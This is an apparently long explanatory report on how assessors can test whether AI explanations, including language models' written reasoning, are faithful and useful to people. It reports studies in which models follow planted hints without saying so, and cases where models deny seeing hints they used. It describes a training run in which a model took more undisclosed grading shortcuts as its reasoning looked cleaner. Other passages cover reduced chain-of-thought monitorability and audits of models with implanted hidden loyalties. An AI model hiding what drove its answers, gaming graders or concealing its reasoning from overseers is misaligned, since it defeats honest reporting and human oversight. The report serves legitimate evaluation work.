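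Later work weakened the case for using the randomisation test to choose between methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that pure noise scores extremely well, because one random map has nothing in common with the next. They also noted that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the scrambled model will ignore it too, so a faithful map should stay blank there after scrambling. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this.

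The test is still worth running on the lender's system, because it takes little effort and could expose a crude failure. The assessor trains a copy of the model on shuffled repayment records and generates letters from it. If nearly all the letters still give the same reasons as before, she should find out whether the program that writes them uses the model at all. If the reasons change, she has learned little, since reasons picked at random would also change.

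### Planting a known cause

The strongest check is to create a case in which the assessor knows the right answer. She adds a column to the lender's training data that has no bearing on repayment, such as whether the application number is odd. She alters the records so that borrowers with odd numbers default far more often, and trains a copy of the model on them. She then switches the column between odd and even and confirms that an odd number lowers an applicant's score by about 60 points. Finally, she runs the lender's attribution method on refused applicants with odd numbers. If the method seldom lists the odd number among the top three reasons, it has missed a large cause of the model's scores.

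An assessor who tests an explanation method by planting a rule in the data must confirm that the model learned the rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the inputs that determine the right answer in the data from the inputs that a model uses, and a faithful explanation has to match the second. If the model did not learn the planted rule, an explanation that leaves it out is correct. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by building small neural networks by hand, so the correct attributions are known in advance.

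Assessors can also plant irrelevant inputs to catch false alarms. One test in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 inputs, 15 of them pure noise. The lender's assessor could add columns of random numbers and count how often the explanations cite them as reasons.

Attributions can't easily show that a missing feature caused a model's output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch planted in the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map of such a mistake can't highlight the patch, because the patch isn't in the image. Credit data are easier because a table can have a column for something the applicant lacks, but only if the lender included that column.

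A method may find the cause the assessor planted but miss others she hasn't thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which used medical images with planted tags, warns of this in its title. Planted causes also tend to be simpler than natural ones, a concern shared by researchers who test tools on language models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret loyalties, and measures how well an automated investigator uncovers them with different tools. Success varied greatly with the training technique used to implant the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

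Even so, tests with planted causes can expose failures that other measures miss. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a neural network's internal activity into features people can interpret. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, versions with some parts fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

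In the lender's case, failing to find what was planted would be strong evidence against the attribution method, and finding it would be moderate evidence in its favour. This tests only the method, so the assessor still needs C2 to check the letters.

### When methods and tests disagree

Two reputable attribution methods can produce different explanations for the same decision about an applicant. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the paper's online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

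Assessors can't rely on a single faithfulness test, because different tests can give conflicting results. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution method that beat leading methods on existing measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight measures and argue that some of these conflicts will not go away because each measure tests a different claim. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model depended on the listed inputs, while sufficiency tests whether those inputs were enough to produce the refusal. If an explanation only lists inputs, it is unclear which claim is meant.

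They give an example from credit. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries 2.5, whatever else is true. The lender can name two reasons. The widely used Shapley method, which averages an input's effect over every order in which inputs could be added, splits the joint effect equally and gives 2 units to each of its causes. The letter therefore names late payments and enquiries. The measures can be worked out for this letter and two alternatives:

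| Reasons named | Risk removed by neutralising them | Risk left when only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and enquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and late payments | 7 | 3 |
| Short history and heavy credit use | 4 | 4 |

The second letter scores better on comprehensiveness, because neutralising the short history removes the whole joint effect of short history and heavy credit use. But the first scores better on sufficiency, because a short history adds no risk without heavy credit use.

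Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Shapley letter gives the applicant no cause to check her credit-use figure, even though correcting it, if it were wrong, would lower her risk by 4 units, more than correcting either reason in the letter. But ranking inputs by their individual effects would miss both causes in a case like the missed payment and the court judgment, so they don't conclude that lenders should always do it.

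C2 is closer to comprehensiveness, which suits applicants deciding whether to challenge a refusal or what to change, because they need to know what the decision depended on. When two inputs have a joint effect, the lender could also name the pair as one reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by proving that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed.

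### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

An applicant who reads that her card balances counted against her will probably infer that paying them down would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can't support this inference. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the gap between this output and the average output for the reference cases. It is also linear, meaning that when a model just adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, and Integrated Gradients are both.
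- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to bend in different directions in different regions, as most neural networks are.
- Some reference cases lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Suppose a user wants to know from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting such an effect when it exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none when it doesn't. Under these conditions, the worst-case performance over all the models in the class satisfies

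specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

For example, if a model's only input is income, and an applicant scores 570 against a reference average of 620, any complete method must attribute the whole difference of −50 to income. Two models that both give her 570 and average 620 over the reference cases will therefore produce identical attributions, even if earning slightly more would raise her score in one and lower it in the other. The attribution depends on how the model scores people with very different incomes, so it doesn't show her how a small change in her own income would affect her score.

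The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

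The theorem has limits. Attributions recover the effects correctly when the model is linear, and gradients do when the change is tiny. The theorem also doesn't show that the −50 is wrong as an account of the gap between the applicant and the reference. Most importantly, it applies only to people who rely on the attributions alone. Someone with access to the model can make the change and observe the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a more than 90% chance of detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, without false alarms, provided that its output can't change too abruptly.

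The theorem doesn't apply to C2 because the assessor runs the model on altered applications. But C2 tests only the replacement she makes, so a pass doesn't mean that an applicant would benefit from slightly lower card balances.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to check. If a lender writes, "had your income been £4,000 higher, we would have approved the loan", the assessor adds £4,000, runs the model once and sees whether the score reaches 600. She should also try £3,000, in case a smaller increase would have been enough, and £5,000, in case the score falls again. If the model has a separate input for the ratio of debt to income, she has to update that too, because a higher income lowers the ratio. A counterfactual that passes these tests is true of the current model, but the lender may retrain the model before the applicant's income rises.

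### The result on C2

The assessor picks 100 of the quarter's refusals at random and runs the C2 test on each, drawing a new set of three random inputs for every applicant. In the invented case, 96 refusals pass and four fail.

She finds the upper bound on the failure rate, p, in the same way as for C1:

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k refusals out of 100. The answer is about 8.9%, which is below the 10% that C2 allows, so C2 is met.

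The lender met the criterion narrowly, since a fifth failure would have pushed the bound just above 10%. A lender with a true failure rate of 4% would pass this test only about 63% of the time, so this one had a somewhat lucky sample or has a true rate below 4%.

The assessor still looks into the four failures. If the named inputs had little effect because other inputs carried the same information, the lender might fix the letters by naming the whole group of related inputs. If the attribution method ranked the wrong inputs, she needs to know which kinds of applicant it affects. If the failures were concentrated among self-employed people, for example, their failure rate would be higher than the overall 4%. A developer can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so the assessor checks that the model and program she tested are the ones the lender used.

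Meeting C2 doesn't make up for failing C1. The letter that gave low income as the third reason, where the log had card balances, could easily pass C2 because of its other two reasons, but it still gave the applicant a false reason for her refusal.

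## Testing the explanations that language models give of themselves

C1 and C2 deal with reasons that a separate program calculates from the lender's credit model. Suppose the lender also uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements, recommend approval or refusal, and explain each recommendation. The language model generates these explanations itself, without an attribution method. Its training data contain many human-written explanations of loan refusals, so it can write a convincing one whatever led to its recommendation.

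Reasoning that the model writes before its recommendation can influence that recommendation, but an explanation it writes afterwards for a loan officer or an applicant can't. The lender might store the reasoning and show people only the later explanation, so an assessor has to test both.

Many researchers accept a model's written reasoning as an accurate account of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025; "CoT" stands for "chain of thought") estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers that built written reasoning into a model or dataset also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 16 of 42.

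### Planting a hint

One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a cause for its answer, as the assessor did with odd application numbers. She asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and she checks whether the explanation mentions the hint.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. The experiment ruled out what the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls the naive picture, in which the question leads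 to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Anthropic makes Claude, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, made models use hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

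Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which makes 41,832 runs. The hint always pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential only if the model changed its answer to that one. This happened 10,276 times. Young then calculated

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

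The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

These rates depend heavily on who decides what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and asked it whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and passed the remaining cases to three other language models.

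| What the hint said | Disclosure rate, Sonnet judge | Disclosure rate, keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

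Models were unusually bad at acknowledging the professor by one method but almost always did so by the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the keyword search alone gives an overall rate of 74.4% on the same cases. An assessor who chose the judge after seeing the results could move a model's rate by 13 points or more, so she should choose the judge and define acknowledgment beforehand. The stricter definition suits the lender's case better, because a sentence that mentions the professor in passing doesn't tell an applicant that the professor's opinion decided the matter.

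She also has to check the judge against people, and a high rate of agreement may not be enough. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with their annotations 80% of the time. But only 36% of the explanations it counted as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the hint. For example, if 16 explanations in 100 mention the hint, a judge could find five of them, miss 11, wrongly count nine others, and still be right 80 times. The invented lender's assessor finds a similar weakness when she tests her judge, so she has people read the explanations instead.

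DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges applied different definitions, and the supplier may have updated the model between the studies. A published rate for a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the version the lender uses.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The shortness of final answers may explain some of this gap, but a lender that showed applicants only the final answer would still leave out the deciding factor.

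### The test on the lender's model

In the invented case, the assessor takes 200 applications for which the language model recommends approval. She adds one line to each file, "The branch manager expects a refusal", and runs the model again. It now recommends refusing 80 of the applicants. Two people read the explanations for those 80 and find that 24 give the manager's expectation as a reason. The disclosure rate is 24/80, or 30%.

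The other 120 applications don't count towards the rate because there is no change to explain. The uncertainty therefore depends on the 80. With p = 0.30, n = 80 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 21% to 41%. If the assessor had required a disclosure rate of even 50%, the model would have clearly failed.

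Some of the 80 recommendations might have changed even without the manager's line, because language models can give different answers to the same question. To check, she runs the original 200 files a second time. If ten recommendations switch to refusal, perhaps ten of the 80 changes were also due to chance. Leaving out ten explanations that don't mention the manager would raise the rate to 24/70, or 34%, so about two-thirds of the remaining explanations would still omit the manager.

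The assessor can't conclude that 70% of the model's everyday explanations are false, since most files contain no such line. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, partly by asking logically contradictory questions. She could ask whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and then whether B is a better risk than A. If the model answers yes both times and gives different grounds, something other than those grounds is probably affecting its answers. The paper finds that reasoning models generally do better than others on such tests but are still not entirely faithful.

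### Whether an omission makes an explanation untrue

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse untrue explanations with incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any short account in words leaves most of it out. An explanation could accurately describe some of what determined the answer without mentioning the hint.

Researchers tested whether models that leave a hint out of one explanation would mention it in another. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. Generating more responses made little difference in these models when the hint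 was hidden in metadata or visual marks.

This is a weaker defence for the lender than for the researchers. If each explanation had an independent 30% chance of mentioning the manager, a set of 16 would include at least one mention more than 99% of the time, but any single applicant would have a 70% chance of receiving an explanation without one. Under the accounting standard, an omission can be a misstatement, so the assessor has to decide whether the missing reason was material, not whether the model's explanation was untrue or merely incomplete. In this case, the missing reason changed the recommendation.

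Some explanations deny what influenced an answer instead of just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models used a hint in a question to answer it but wrote that they saw no hints. The assessor should count such denials separately, because they are false by any definition.

### Changing the written reasoning

Hint tests change the question, but an assessor can also keep the question the same and change the model's reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

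Zaman and Srivastava took only explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and for one model and hint the figure reached 60%. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it didn't mention the hint.

If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. A capable model may know the answer to an easy question without any reasoning, so its low dependence on the written reasoning may reflect ability. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this problem in its title. The reasoning might still correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

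If the answer changes, the assessor knows that the text affected it, but not whether the text was complete. Suppose the model first wrote "two small overdrafts, quickly repaid", but writes "two overdrafts, which suggest poor control" when the manager's line is in the file. The harsher sentence may have led to the refusal, but it doesn't mention the manager's line, which caused the model to write it.

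Causal mediation analysis separates these routes. The assessor mixes files and reasoning texts and records the probability that the model recommends refusal:

| File | Reasoning inserted | Invented probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Written for the original file | 0.10 |
| With the manager's line | Written for the original file | 0.35 |
| Original | Written for the file with the manager's line | 0.50 |

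The direct effect of the line is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. In their main experiments with the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for every model and task, even though they used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The assessor needs grey-box access for this analysis because she has to insert reasoning and read probabilities.

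### When a model has to write its reasoning down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a broader reply to the hint tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts that readers cannot take everything in a model's written reasoning at face value. But it considers complete faithfulness a very high bar, and suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps the model with tasks requiring memory or planning. On this view, the text needs only to contain enough information for the purpose at hand, and METR's experiments suggest that it might.

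The case for treating a model's written reasoning as evidence is strongest for tasks that the model can't do without writing. A model can follow a manager's expectation without writing out any reasoning, so the expectation can influence the recommendation without appearing in the text. But if a model adds up 90 days of irregular income wrongly when it has to answer immediately, and correctly when it can write down subtotals, it is probably using the subtotals, and the assessor can check them against the bank statement. The arithmetic can therefore be useful evidence even if the disclosure rate for the manager's line is 30%, although correct arithmetic doesn't show that the total decided the recommendation.

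Fewer tasks will meet this condition as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models were better at reasoning without writing if they predicted text better (had lower perplexity) after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's ability to control what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how much an overseer can learn from the reasoning, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to oversee in this way.

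draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. This would help the lender's assessor to decide where to look, but she should still run the income task with and without reasoning on the lender's own model. The result lapses when the lender replaces that model with a better one.

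### Predicting answers to changed questions

Hint tests also have a practical weakness because they yield fewer cases as models become harder to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on tricking the model. It tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it describes how the model decides.

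They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model read a short profile, answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained its answer. A second model then saw a similar profile and predicted how the first would answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The two profiles came from real data and differed in at most two features, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that trouble attribution tests. Mayne and colleagues used five predictor models and 7,000 pairs of profiles, and calculated

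normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove nine of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations improved accuracy on average.

Some of this predictive gain could come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanations seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack, but most of the predictive value was available without that information. The result is therefore better evidence that the explanations are useful than that they accurately describe the model's inner workings.

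Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Across all models, the gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

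On the income question, which is the closest to the lender's work, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second profile had a different education level or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not generally hiding social bias. Their measure is an average, which they warn may not give enough assurance where every case matters, and a loan applicant could still get a misleading explanation when the average is good.

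The assessor can run this test on the lender's model with pairs of real applications. She should report the share of highly misleading explanations alongside the gain. C3 covers a similar question about people, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants and language models as predictors.

### Asking how the developer trained the reasoning

Two models trained very differently can produce equally clear reasoning, but the training affects how far an assessor can trust that reasoning. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on written reasoning. It measured how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways of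 getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, and how often the reasoning mentioned them.

Over the run, shortcut-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run.

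This is one small experiment, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, the assessor has good reason to ask whether any reward or penalty depended on the text of the reasoning. The lender probably bought its language model and can't answer, so she needs a statement from the supplier. If the supplier won't give one, she should say so in her report and put less weight on reasoning that looks clean.

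In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training method that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to overseers, and the reasoning improved in all three. But reasoning can predict an answer without stating what caused it, so the assessor would still run the hint test on a model trained this way.

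She should also write some of her own hints, because a developer can train on public tests. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers might end up teaching models to mention planted hints without making them any more likely to mention the factors that matter in ordinary use. Public tests do save work and make results comparable. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets for testing written reasoning, with code that makes the results less sensitive to noise.

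### Looking inside the model

An assessor with white-box access can look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it most resembles. They tried it on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, such as "Stanford" or "professor". Hint words still appeared among the tool's top five at some points inside the network, often where the model was stating its answer, changing direction with a word like "however", or starting a numbered step.

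These traces suggest that the hint was still active while the model wrote about other things. They don't show that the hint changed the answer, which is why Zaman and Srivastava added the mediation analysis. They also didn't measure how often the logit lens misses an influence or detects one that isn't there.

Most of the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed nearly all the known features, and the tools in *AuditBench* had mixed success. An assessor who finds nothing with an interpretability tool has therefore learned little.

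She can measure a tool's reliability on the lender's model, because the hint test has already given her cases with known answers. Say the tool flags the manager's line as influential in 60 of the 80 applications where it changed the recommendation, and in 30 of the 120 where it didn't. It detects 75% of the real changes and raises a false alarm in 25% of the other cases. If such a line decides only one recommendation in 20 in ordinary use, then

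chance that a flagged case is real = (0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 14%

About six in seven flags would be false. The tool could still help her choose which files to rerun with the line removed, and the rerun would give much better evidence than the flag.

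## Testing whether people understand an explanation and can use it

A lender can accurately explain a refusal and still leave the applicant with the wrong idea of what to do next. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank sends a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation. She sets out to make the changes it describes, assuming that the explanation will still hold when she is two years older. The explanation doesn't say that it will, and for this bank's model it won't.

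Readers could easily make similar mistakes with the invented lender's letters, because the letters don't say how far any of the named inputs would have to change to alter the decision. C1 and C2 can't reveal this problem because neither test involves a reader. The assessor therefore also needs C3, which requires people who read the letter to predict which changes would alter the decision better than people who don't.

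Researchers seldom test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a user test or interview in their title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people. The true share is probably higher, since the search would have missed studies that mentioned their user tests only in the main text, and many of the papers may not have proposed anything to test. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. Even by that count, most explanation methods a lender could buy have probably never been tested with users.

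### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three grades by how close they come to real use:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
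- In a functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part, and a formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation.

C2 belongs to the last grade. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most suitable once someone has shown with human participants that they track something useful, and nobody has shown this for C2.

The first grade gives the strongest evidence. The lender's assessor could follow refused applicants for a year and count how many reapplied successfully. But she would need a comparison group of applicants who received no reasons, which would be unfair to them, and unlawful wherever lenders have to give reasons. A good result would also be hard to attribute to the letters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about medical trials. If patients do better when doctors use an AI system, the trial supports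 the tested combination of model, doctors and workflow, but doesn't separately validate the model's explanations.

C3 is therefore a human-grounded test, which is cheaper, but its results may not carry over to real life. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real one. In the first experiment, participants saw photographs of meals and predicted whether an AI would call them high in fat. In the second, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The AI explained itself by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients. Those predicting the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals more, while those making their own judgements preferred and trusted the ingredients more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study explanations they would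 otherwise skim.

This is a fair objection to C3, but it applies less to applicants than to loan officers. An officer has a decision to make and can ignore the explanation, whereas an applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies is trying to predict the model's output, which is also the volunteers' task in C3.

### Predicting what the model will do

Two prediction tests are common. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, which C3 uses, they predict how changing a case they have already seen would affect the output.

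In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests on five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants made each set of predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them. The model had got half the cases wrong, so nobody could score well just by working out the right answer.

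The 2,166 responses showed a clear benefit in only two of the 20 comparisons Hase and Bansal report. On the income records, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points (plus or minus 9) from an average of 71%. On counterfactual tests, a method that compared each case with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 points from 63%. With 20 comparisons, it would be unsurprising for one to show a benefit by chance. Showing people four kinds of explanation together had no clear benefit.

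Explanations written by language models have produced similarly small gains. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer variations on a yes-or-no question. When they saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. They made predictions worse when a vivid but irrelevant detail led someone to abandon a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers had a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

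### Catching the model's mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's predicted price. The model used either two or eight features but made the same predictions in both cases, so only the presentation differed.

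People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its prices best, but they were no more inclined than others to follow it when doing so would have helped. The last test used a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that figure stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

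Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. A lender could likewise tell its loan officers when an applicant resembles few people in the training data, which would also address NIST's "knowledge limits" principle.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either would alone. Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI alone would have done better still. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants, with around 100 in each group, judged beer reviews or book reviews,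 or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the averages hid these opposite effects. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

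Language models have made this problem more pressing, because they supply a fluent justification with almost every answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three explanations did. Links can help only people who use them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the linked evidence.

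Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants couldn't check. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

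| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. These results are more favorable than their conclusion that written reasoning persuades people without informing them. Of the additions in the table, only arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people per group, though, any of these differences could easily change in a larger study.

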